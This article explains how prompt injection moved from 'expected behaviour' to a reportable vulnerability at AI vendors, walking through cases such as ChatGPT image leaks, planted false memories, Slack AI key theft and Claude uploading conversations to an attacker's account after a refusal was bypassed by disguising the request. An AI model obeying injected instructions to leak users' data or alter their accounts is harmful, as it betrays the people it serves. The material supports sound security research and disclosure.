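# How prompt injection became a reportable security vulnerability at AI vendors

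## Prompt injection and how security flaws are reported

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. An attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them against the intent of the software's developer or user. The damage depends on what the software can access. A translation tool produces nonsense, while an assistant with access to a mailbox may send private messages to a stranger. Microsoft (2025) counts one form of the attack, indirect prompt injection, among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerability reports it receives. AI vendors at first closed many prompt injection reports as expected behaviour of the model. They now pay for some reports, and some of the reported flaws get a number in the public catalogue that also lists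 flaws in browsers and operating systems.

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples that made OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon a translation task. The software developer Simon Willison (2022) then coined the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published on 12 September, by analogy with an older attack called SQL injection. According to the security researcher Johann Rehberger (2024) in *Trust No AI*, the company Preamble had found the behaviour earlier and reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022.

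### Why a model follows instructions in its data

The developer of an LLM application writes its instructions in ordinary language. The application combines them with other text the task needs, such as the user's question and the contents of a web page, and sends everything to the model as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words, encoded as numbers). The model computes a likely continuation of that sequence. Nothing in this computation ensures that only the developer's text functions as instructions, so an instruction on the web page can also affect the continuation.

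SQL injection begins with the same mistake. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. If a program pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, a malicious visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Programmers reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never executes the text. In 2022 Willison hoped for a model interface with the same separation, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models then available. According to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, this is because a database processes commands and data differently, whereas an LLM only predicts the next token. David C thinks prompt injection may never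 be fully prevented and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that an outsider manipulates into using them on the outsider's behalf.

Model makers wrap each stretch of text in tags that label its source (the developer's system prompt, the user, the output of a tool) and train the model not to obey commands in tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags determine how a model internally represents the source of text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probes to text that sounded like a user but carried the tool tag. In one model, the probes gave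 such text an 88% probability of being the user's and a 9% probability of being tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Probes need access to a model's internals, which most commercial vendors do not give, so applying the finding to closed products is an inference.

Plain injections fail against many recent models. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, a standard injection hidden in a web page worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one. Attacks that are adapted to a defence can succeed far more often. Milad Nasr and colleagues, a team that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested such attacks against twelve published defences. Willison (2025) recounts in *New prompt injection papers* that the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against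 most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. A developer therefore has to assume that some injections will get through.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the person using the system types the instructions. Goodside's translation examples are direct injections, as are the many cases in which a user gets a chatbot to print its system prompt. The harm is often limited to the user's own session or the developer's embarrassment.

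In indirect, or third-party, injection, an outsider attacks a victim by leaving instructions where the victim's AI system will find them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and showed that text on a web page, invisible to the human visitor, could steer the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser. The paper also named email assistants as a likely target. The attacker needs no account on the victim's system and no special file format. White text on a white background is enough, and Microsoft notes that even a plain text file can carry an injection.

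In a jailbreak, a user's prompt gets a model to produce output its maker has forbidden, such as a recipe for napalm. Willison has argued since March 2024 that people should stop calling this prompt injection. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, whereas a jailbreak targets the model's safety training. The distinction is less clear in practice, as he concedes, because many chat products put some of their content rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them.

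How a flaw is labelled affects whether a vendor accepts a report of it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 AI companies and found that 71% of the policies that took a position on prompt injection accepted reports of it, compared with 27% for jailbreaks.

### A mail assistant that leaks a message

The running example is an attack on an employee, the victim, who uses an AI assistant that answers questions about her mailbox. An application developer built and runs the assistant. A model maker, which may be the same company, trained the LLM inside it. The attacker is an outsider who knows only the victim's email address. The attack passes through four components.

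1. The attacker sends the victim an email that contains instructions in text she does not see. Some days later she asks the assistant about her recent mail. *Retrieval*, the component that searches the mailbox and selects messages, puts the attacker's email into the prompt next to a confidential one.
2. The *model* follows the hidden instructions. Its answer includes an image whose web address points to the attacker's server, with the contents of the confidential message written into the address.
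3. The *output display* turns the answer into a formatted page and tries to load the image.
4. A *network rule*, typically a list of sites from which the application may load content, should stop the request. If the rule is missing or too generous, the request goes out, and the attacker reads the message in the server's log.

The victim has not clicked on anything. Moving her data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration. It crosses a security boundary, which is a separation between parties or privileges that the vendor promises to enforce. In this case, an outsider may send her email but may not read her mail.

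Real cases have followed this course closely. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the firm Aim Labs used an email and an automatically loaded image against a Microsoft assistant, getting around a network rule through an address belonging to Microsoft's own Teams service. Rehberger lists eleven products in which he found and reported leaks through displayed images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat. Willison (2026) noted in May that messages sent by a Microsoft agent could still leak data in the same way. In a variant that Michael Bargury showed at the DEF CON security conference in 2024, an email made Microsoft Copilot present a link, and the data leaked only if the user clicked it (Willison, *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*).

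Stealing data through prompt injection requires three things at once, which Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, and vendors usually remove the outside communication. After Rehberger reported an image leak, Microsoft blocked that route with a deterministic defence, which works every time regardless of what the model produces. Filters and training are probabilistic defences, which only make the model less likely to obey injected instructions. The application developer can therefore fix the leak without changing how easily the model is manipulated, which is one reason people disagree about what exactly the vulnerability was.

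### The ordinary life of a vulnerability report

Security staff distinguish between weaknesses, vulnerabilities and exploits. A weakness is a type of flaw, such as pasting untrusted text into a database query. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues these types. A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a particular product. The CVE Program, which maintains the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, also requires that someone be able to exploit it to harm confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system works). An exploit is the specific means of causing that harm, such as the attacker's email in the mail assistant example.

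The weakness behind a prompt injection is hard to classify. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) has an entry for prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which covers products that build prompts in a way that causes the model to fail to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. According to the entry's guidance, indirect injections and jailbreaks may have a different root cause and belong under other entries.

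A vendor should publish a disclosure policy before anyone reports a flaw. The policy sets out where to send reports, which products and kinds of flaw are in scope, and how researchers must behave while testing. It may include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Some vendors also run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports within the scope. Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the AI vendors in their sample ran a bounty, about 16% had a disclosure programme without payment, and another 36% had no public channel for reports. Safe harbours appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of those that did not.

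A researcher might find an SQL injection in a web-shop package that merchants install on their own servers, and send the vendor a description, the affected version and a harmless exploit as proof. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, which has coordinated such cases since 1988, calls the next phase validation and prioritisation (formerly triage). An analyst repeats the attack to confirm that it works. This takes minutes for a database flaw, because the same input gives the same result. But an LLM may follow a hidden instruction on one run and ignore it on the next, so the analyst who tests the mail assistant could fail to reproduce a real leak.

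The analyst also decides whether the report is in scope. If it isn't, the vendor can close it even when the attack works. If it is, the vendor rates its severity, commonly with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score rises with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and falls if the attacker needs an account or the victim has to take part. The score and the vendor's own priorities influence how soon the engineers start work and, in a bounty program, how much the finder earns.

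The engineers then write and test a fix. The shop's developers switch to a parameterised query, which removes the flaw. The mail assistant's developer can block outside images or tighten the network rule, but will also have to look for other ways the data could get out, such as a clickable link or a tool that sends messages.

Meanwhile, the flaw may get a CVE identifier, a public number for that one vulnerability, assigned by a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Many vendors are CNAs and, under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, get the first chance to number flaws in their own products. CERT/CC's *What is CVE?* explains that if the vendor is not a CNA, the finder can ask MITRE, which also assigns numbers, or turn to CERT/CC for help. A short record accompanies the number. One from November 2026, filed under the CWE entry for prompt injection, concerns the open-source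 program DeepSeek-Reasonix. It credits the person who reported the flaw, rates its severity as medium (5.3), and lists the affected versions up to 2.52.0 and the version to upgrade to, 2.53.0.

If all goes well, publication comes last. In coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps the flaw private while the vendor works on it, and the two agree on a publication date. Merchants who run the shop package still have to install the update, and attackers can read the notice from the day it is published.

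A researcher whose report is accepted can receive money, public credit and, where the policy has a safe harbour, some protection from a lawsuit. A rejected report may bring none of these. The vendor learns of a flaw before criminals use it and gets time to fix it. Earlier studies that Piao and colleagues cite found that bounties increase the number of reported flaws, often at a lower cost than internal security work.

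A CVE number helps customers act on a flaw. Their security staff can use it to confirm that a news story, a vendor's notice and a scanning tool's alert all concern the same flaw, and OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* describes how they use the records to decide what to fix first. The mail assistant's customers may have nothing to install, because the developer fixes the flaw on its own servers, but they would still want to know that confidential messages could have leaked outside the company before the repair.

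## Why vendors first closed reports as expected behaviour

A vendor's analyst can close a report even after seeing the attack work. For prompt injection, analysts mostly gave one of two reasons. *Expected behaviour* (also "intended behaviour" or "a feature") means the product worked as designed. *Model safety issue* means the fault lies in what the model wrote or did, so the people who train the model should deal with it, rather than the people who repair the software around it. Either label takes the report out of the security process, so nobody schedules a security fix and the finder earns no bounty.

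Both labels can be accurate and still leave out the harm. In the mail assistant example, displaying images is a feature and obeying a hidden instruction is a failing of the model, but the combination sends the confidential message to the attacker.

### Preamble's report to OpenAI, May 2022

On 3 May 2022, Jon Cefalu of Preamble emailed OpenAI about an attack on GPT-3. His first examples concerned classification, in which a developer asks the model to sort text into categories and the text itself controls the answer. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggested ways to reduce the risk on 19 May. The published timeline lists no decision by OpenAI, so the case shows a report that led to no repair rather than one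 that was refused outright.

Preamble kept the finding private until 22 September, ten days after Willison named the attack. Cefalu wrote in a 23 September comment on a blog post by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2022) that he was releasing the report because the attack was in the news and people had begun using it in the wild. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, also credits Cefalu with the first report to OpenAI.

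OpenAI could ship little in response. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* acknowledges that the flaw had no quick, easy fix in GPT-3, which is why it still existed when other researchers found it months later. An attack would also have done little harm in the tasks Cefalu first described, because a hijacked classifier returns the wrong category but doesn't send private email to a stranger.

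### OpenAI's bounty exclusions, April 2023

OpenAI (2023) opened a bug bounty on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. It ran the programme through Bugcrowd, which receives and sorts reports for vendors. The rules put issues with the content of model prompts and responses "strictly out of scope", unless they had an additional "directly verifiable security impact" on a covered service. SC Media's *OpenAI to pay up to $20,000 for ChatGPT bug bounty program* lists jailbreaks and getting the model to say or do bad things as examples of excluded issues. Researchers could submit these issues through a separate feedback form.

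OpenAI also gave its reason on the programme's page, which TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes. It said model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. Reports sent through the form would reach the researchers who could use them to improve the model.

There are good reasons for this position. A bounty suits a defect that an engineer can find and fix. When a user gets a chatbot to produce a slur, the model is continuing text as it always does, but its training has left that continuation too likely. No line of code is wrong. Further training can make one wording fail while many others still work, so a programme that paid for each wording could pay repeatedly for the same flaw. OpenAI also had no general fix to apply, because nobody had found one.

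The argument fits jailbreaks best, because the complaint there is only about the model's output. It fits less well when an outsider uses the model to reach someone else's data, and the exception for a verifiable security impact could cover such reports. Reviewers still had to decide which reports qualified, and in the programme's first days they accepted or rejected about 75% of submissions within three hours, according to Bugcrowd data cited by SC Media.

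### Images that leaked ChatGPT conversations, 2023

On 9 April 2023, two days before the bounty opened, Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT could leak a conversation through an image. Roman Samoilenko had independently found the same flaw at the end of March. ChatGPT formatted its answers with Markdown, a notation that can embed an image by giving its web address, and it automatically loaded such images from any site. As in the mail assistant example, an injected instruction could make the model write private text into the image's address, in this case a summary of the conversation.

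In *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023), Rehberger demonstrated the attack with a plugin, an add-on that let ChatGPT fetch outside content. An instruction on a web page made ChatGPT send text the user had typed earlier in the chat to Rehberger's server. He had pointed out to OpenAI that plugins would let outsiders exploit the flaw remotely. OpenAI replied that the image behaviour was a feature and it planned no changes. *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, a later post on his blog Embrace The Red, gives the outcome of the April report as "won't fix". He sent OpenAI a draft of that post on 23 September and got only an automated response.

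Meanwhile, OpenAI added custom instructions, which are text that ChatGPT attaches to every exchange. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* showed that an attacker could insert instructions there that kept leaking data in later chats. In November OpenAI let customers build and share custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. Rehberger made one that offered a game of tic-tac-toe, asked the player for an email address and password, and sent them to his server through a hidden image. Strictly speaking this was not prompt injection, because the attacker had written the GPT's own instructions, but the data left by the same route. He reported it on 13 November. OpenAI closed the ticket as "Not Applicable" on 15 November and did not answer two follow-up questions, according to Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*.

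The defence that no patch existed fits the image leak poorly, because a company could stop this leak in the application without changing the model, as with the mail assistant. Rehberger had reported the same kind of leak in Bing Chat to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, a day before his report to OpenAI, and Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* records a fix on 15 June. He wrote that Google Bard and Anthropic's Claude had also fixed such issues by December.

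OpenAI made such a change in December 2023. Rehberger posted about the tic-tac-toe GPT on 12 December, according to SecurityWeek, and Willison (2023) had written about the fix by 21 December. The ChatGPT web application began checking with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before displaying the image. Willison thought the design was odd because OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside sites.

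The fix had gaps, which Rehberger described in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. He prepared 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them passed the check. An attacker could use those nine to leak small amounts of data, one character per request. The check ran in the user's application rather than on OpenAI's servers, so each application needed its own version, and the iPhone app did not have one yet.

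### False memories in ChatGPT, 2024

The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reports that OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024 and released it more widely in September. The feature stores facts about a user, such as a name or a preference, and adds them to later conversations. The model saves a memory by calling a tool, which is a function the application provides.

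In May 2024 Rehberger reported that text from an outsider could trigger this tool. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes three ways to do this. When a user referred to a Google document in a chat, instructions in the document created new memories, and an uploaded image could do the same. Web pages were harder to use because ChatGPT at first refused to save anything a page told it to save. Rehberger got past this only some of the time, for instance by having the page ask for a picture as well. He could plant dozens of memories at once or delete all existing ones. A small "Memory updated" notice was the main sign that anything had happened.

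OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not treat it as a security vulnerability. An analyst could reasonably have reached that decision because the memory tool stored what the model passed to it, as designed, and the error was that the model called it. The demonstration also sent no data to the attacker. Rehberger objected that the attack damaged integrity, since an outsider had altered records in the victim's account, which affected every later conversation. His objection rests on an ordinary security criterion, as integrity is one of the three properties in the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability.

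In June Rehberger sent OpenAI a second report, which combined the false memory with the image leak. The planted memory contained an instruction for ChatGPT to add each new message and reply to the address of an invisible image. After one visit to a malicious page, everything the victim typed in any later chat went to the attacker. This worked in ChatGPT's macOS app because OpenAI had released the app without the protection it had added to the web version in December. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* records that OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 1.2024.247 in September 2024, and that Rehberger presented it publicly on 20 September.

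OpenAI had closed off the image route, but a web page or document could still write to the memory, the behaviour Rehberger had reported in May. He continued to contest the label. For Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, he planted a memory that made ChatGPT answer every question with a maintenance notice until the user found and deleted the memory. This showed that an outsider could cause a loss of availability without any data leaving the account. In December 2024, the security company Tenable contacted OpenAI about another way to plant memories, through comments on popular websites that a victim asks ChatGPT to summarise. When published, Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* listed no deployed solution.

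### Slack AI and the public channel, August 2024

Slack is a workplace messaging service with public channels, open to everyone in an organisation's workspace, and private ones. Slack AI answers questions by searching the messages the person asking is allowed to read. On 14 August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor reported that an attacker could use a public channel to obtain a secret from a private one.

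In the demonstration, a developer had saved an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both messages to the model. The model followed the attacker's instruction and produced a link, presented as a way to log in again, that contained the key in its address. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker. The answer cited only the private channel as its source, so the developer had little chance of tracing the attack.

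Slack asked for more information on 15 August and asked another question the next day. PromptArmor answered both times, sent videos and screenshots, and said it intended to publish. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It wrote that the information requested in the first video had been posted in a public channel, that all members of a workspace can search public channels, and that this was "intended behavior."

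That statement about public channels is true, and Slack would have been right to close the report if the video had shown only a public message turning up in a search. But PromptArmor's complaint was about the private key, which the victim could read and the attacker could not. The key left through a link that the attacker's message had caused the model to write. Slack had checked who may read a public message but had not addressed how such a message can affect the model's output when the model processes it together with a private one.

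PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) described a scenario in which a malicious user of the same workspace could phish colleagues for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances". It said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, but did not explain what the patch changed. The attacker did need an account and the victim had to click, but these limits affect only the severity of the flaw, and Slack had rejected the report altogether.

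### Anthropic's file interface, October 2025

By 2025 Anthropic's Claude could write and run code in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with access to a few approved internet addresses. The default setting, "Package managers only", was meant for downloading software packages. Rehberger noticed that the approved addresses also included Anthropic's own API, which customers can use to upload files to their accounts.

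Rehberger's attack, described in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, begins when a user asks Claude to analyse a document from the attacker. Instructions in the document make Claude save the user's most recent conversation to a file and run code that uploads it. The code contains the attacker's API key, so the file goes to the attacker's account instead of the user's. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes. The attack worked on the first attempt. Claude then refused it repeatedly, apparently because a visible key looked suspicious, until Rehberger disguised the request better.

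Rehberger reported this on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, another company that handles reports for vendors. An hour later the ticket was closed as out of scope, on the grounds that this was a model safety issue. Rehberger replied in his post: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." He also suggested a fix that didn't involve the model, which was for the sandbox to let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's best argument was that its documentation had disclosed the danger. The documentation warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to malicious third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected.

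On 30 October Anthropic reversed the decision. It confirmed that data exfiltration flaws of this kind were in scope and said it had closed the ticket because of a mistake in its process. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an attacker could still use the same upload route to steal loan documents from a connected folder. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but had not fixed it.

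### What changed between refusal and acceptance

Stronger proof of harm explains the ChatGPT memory case better than the others. OpenAI dismissed the planted memories in May 2024, then fixed the leak after Rehberger showed in June that a memory could make ChatGPT send out every later conversation. In other cases, proof of harm was not enough. Rehberger's 2023 plugin demonstration sent a user's text to his server, but OpenAI left the image behaviour in place for months. His report to Anthropic was closed even though the attack it described took a conversation out of the victim's account.

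New features made the attacks more serious. Plugins let outsiders put text into a chat, memory let a successful injection persist, and network access gave Claude another way to send data out. Slack AI began drawing on uploaded files the day PromptArmor reported its finding. PromptArmor had tested before that change, but thought a document with hidden instructions would now probably work, in which case the attacker might not need an account. Still, the vendors' decisions did not closely track changes in features. OpenAI maintained its refusal after plugins arrived, and Anthropic changed its mind within five days about a product whose capabilities had not changed.

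Publicity fits the timing better. Slack patched its product on the day PromptArmor published, one day after rejecting the report. After Rehberger published his finding, Anthropic told him it was in scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. PromptArmor also found that OpenAI's log viewer for developers leaked data through images, and OpenAI confirmed the flaw after seeing the article about it. Publication may have embarrassed the companies, or it may have brought the reports to people who understood them better than the first analyst had, but the dates don't show which. Publicity doesn't always work quickly either. Rehberger had been writing about ChatGPT's image leak for months before OpenAI acted.

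The model safety category changed less than the outcomes of reports did. In October 2025, Anthropic said that its existing rule already covered the report, which means that someone had wrongly labelled it a model safety issue. OpenAI's 2023 exclusions also had an exception that seems to cover the image leak. OpenAI's policy for assigning CVE identifiers still excludes model safety problems such as jailbreaks and hallucinations.

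OpenAI has added another place to send reports, its Safety Bug Bounty. The programme accepts third-party injections that reliably take over a victim's agent, even if they do not meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability. Staff can also move reports between the safety and security programmes, so a report sent to the wrong one is more likely to reach someone who will act on it.

Anthropic refused a bounty on quite different grounds for a leak that Willison (2026) described in July. Ayush Paul had found that Claude's tool for reading web pages would follow links inside a page it had already fetched. His website offered Claude a series of links, one for each letter, and the links Claude followed could spell out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said its own staff had already found the flaw. It then removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

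## Security impact: the test that separates a vulnerability from a bad answer

OpenAI's 2023 bounty rules made an exception for a "directly verifiable security impact", but analysts still had to decide what counted as one. Microsoft and Google published more detailed criteria in August and October of that year. Neither company words its criteria as a single test, but together they come down to three questions:

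1. Is the person harmed someone other than the attacker?
2. Did the attack cross a security boundary, so that the attacker could read or do something the product promises to prevent?
3. Did data reach the attacker, or did the system take an action the victim had not asked for?

An analyst can answer these questions without knowing why the model followed the attacker's instructions, or whether the fault lies in the model or in the software around it. A false or offensive answer alone does not count as a vulnerability. Microsoft likewise says in its 2025 account of its defences that an injection can manipulate a model's output in various ways, only some of which lead to a security impact.

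### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft calls its published guide to rating flaws a "bug bar". Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an early supplement to it for machine learning, covering attacks such as corrupting training data and copying a model. The closest entry to prompt injection was "neural net reprogramming", in which a crafted query makes a system perform a task its creator did not intend. They gave the example of someone using a facial recognition service to make deepfakes, and treated this abuse as a reason to close the person's account.

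In August 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* announced a new bug bar with three categories:

- *Inference manipulation* changes the model's response to an individual request and leaves the model itself as it was. The attacker either injects a command or makes a small change to a valid input that consistently produces a wrong result, such as an altered photograph that an image classifier mislabels.
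- *Model manipulation* happens during training, when an attacker tampers with the data, the training code or the model's design.
- *Inferential information disclosure* means working out hidden information from the model's answers, such as whether a person's record was in the training data or what another user typed.

Microsoft classes prompt injection as inference manipulation. It at first used the name "command injection" to make clear that adding text to a prompt is not a vulnerability in itself, and to cover commands hidden in images. Irrelevant text may change nothing, but a command that makes the model perform a completely different task does count. Severity depended on what the product did with the manipulated response. If only the attacker saw it, the report was out of scope. Microsoft gave a higher severity to responses that other users saw directly, or that fed into decisions affecting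 them.

By June 2026 Microsoft had retitled the document *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*. It now uses the term prompt injection and builds the harm into the definition, since the injected instructions must cause unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". The table for model manipulation is gone. The main ratings are these:

| What the attacker can do | Microsoft's severity |
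|---|---|
| Steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction | Critical |
| Do the same with some user interaction, such as a click | Important |
| Extract what other users typed | Important for confidential data, Low for general or public data |
| Reconstruct training records, or infer sensitive facts about the people in them | Important for confidential data, Moderate for general data, Low for public data |
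| Infer whether a record was in the training data, or what the data set as a whole contained | Moderate for confidential data, Low for general or public data |
| Copy the model | Critical for a confidential model, Important for a general one, Low for a public one |

The first two rows apply to both prompt injection and altered inputs. Microsoft has a separate entry for an attacker who can only influence or manipulate the output. The data classes, such as "confidential" and "general", come from Microsoft's older bug bar for online services.

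Microsoft treats the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy an attack is. In a 2026 case, the security firm Varonis combined three bugs into an attack called SearchLeak. *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described the attack as needing a single click. The table would rate that Important, but Microsoft classed the attack as critical and issued a patch, according to CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain Turns the AI Assistant Into a Data Theft Partner*.

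Microsoft's current document also lists content problems, including hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and false information about elections. To decide whether to investigate one, Microsoft considers how detailed the answer is and whether the same information is easily available elsewhere. It gives these problems no severity rating, so it can investigate a bad answer without counting it as a vulnerability.

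### Google's criteria

Google (2023) published its own table on 26 October 2023, as part of an expansion of its reward programme. The table divides attacks into those the company would consider for a reward and those it would not:

| Kind of attack | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Injections that victims cannot see and that change their account or assets; injections into tools whose responses are the basis for decisions directly affecting victims; extraction of a system prompt that contains sensitive information | Jailbreaks, false statements and other bad content in the tester's own session |
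| Extraction of training data | Sensitive, non-public data | Public or nonsensitive data |
| Manipulation of the model | Backdoors and poisoned training data, when the model's output changes a victim's account or data | The same attacks without that effect |
| Misclassification | Reliably fooling a security control in a way an attacker can exploit | Wrong outputs with no feasible path to harm |
| Model theft | The exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | An inexact copy, or a model that is not confidential |

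Google also excluded uses of AI that do nothing new, such as getting a chatbot to answer a harmful question when the answer is already online.

Read literally, Google's entries for prompt attacks don't cover the attack on the mail assistant, which copies the victim's message and sends it out but changes nothing in her account. A report of that attack could still qualify, because Google accepted any other flaw that clearly met its general requirements for a security or abuse issue. Researchers had to rely on that clause for what became one of the most common kinds of injection report.

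The table was still part of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* in March 2025. Google defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, a social network may show users which of their contacts have joined, but without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use this feature to build a large database of targets. According to the rules, a security vulnerability needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent to the feature, so Google may keep the feature and add protections. Google could therefore reward a report about behaviour it could not remove. OpenAI, by contrast, had excluded model safety issues from its own bounty partly because they had no direct fix.

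In October 2025 Google moved these AI issues into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google staff admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear". The new programme has eight categories, and the most serious covers attacks that modify a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". Theft of sensitive data is now explicitly in scope, which closes the gap in the 2023 table. Persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment is also explicitly in scope, and the false memories Rehberger planted in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had dismissed as a model safety issue, seem to fit that description.

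Reports about bad content go through the feedback function in each Google product. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that this function records the model version and the user's context, which safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

In *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo told the DEF CON conference in 2026 that the programme covers data theft and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's examples of qualifying bugs include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that summarises a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Google excludes injections that only change the content of an answer, so SecurityWeek's *Google Offers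 Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* was too broad in reporting that prompt injections are outside the programme.

### Five cases

The mail assistant case passes on every question. The victim is not the attacker, the attacker has no right to read her mail, and the confidential message ends up on the attacker's server. Google's email example is almost the same attack. Under Microsoft's ratings, the severity depends on how the message gets out. If it leaks through an image that the assistant loads automatically, the victim has done nothing more than ask an ordinary question about her mail. Researchers call this a zero-click attack, and Microsoft would rate it Critical. If she must click a link that the assistant shows her, the rating drops to Important.

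Leaks through images are now among the most common vulnerabilities in AI applications, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, which credits Microsoft as the first vendor to acknowledge and address such a leak. New zero-click attacks still appear. On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar ways to steal data from Copilot users, together called ReLeak.

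Under this test, Slack would also have had to accept PromptArmor's 2024 report, because a key from a private channel reached someone without access to that channel.

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot in their own session, for example to get a recipe for napalm, has not read anyone else's data or entered anyone else's account. Microsoft and Google both keep such reports out of their vulnerability ratings. The recipe could still hurt a stranger, but that harm depends on what the user does afterwards, and the product has not given the user power over another customer. Microsoft may investigate the answer as a content problem. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its description of such problems covers answers containing information that is not readily available to the public.

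In 2023 Microsoft listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability whose severity depended on how confidential the prompt was. In its current document, Microsoft states that such extraction "is not considered to be a vulnerability". Under its 2023 table, Google accepted a report of a leaked system prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information.

The two policies differ if a developer has put a password in the prompt. Google would accept the report under its rule, while Microsoft's current wording makes no exception for secrets. Microsoft's rule has the practical advantage of giving developers no reason to think the prompt is a safe place to keep a password. If the password opened a customer database, an attacker who used it would cross a much clearer boundary than the one around the prompt.

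**Invented code execution.** When a user asks a chatbot to run a command, the model can write a convincing result without running anything. Its training data included many examples of command output, so it can produce a plausible list of files or the name of an administrator account. A researcher may then report that an outsider can run code on the vendor's servers, which would be a very serious flaw if true. Microsoft's Copilot bounty terms exclude cases where the model only simulates running code.

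A researcher can check whether an assistant ran a command by choosing one whose result the model could not guess, such as one that contacts a server the researcher controls. Running the command may not be enough to show a vulnerability, because many assistants run code for users as a normal feature. The researcher also has to show that the code reached something the user should not have been able to reach.

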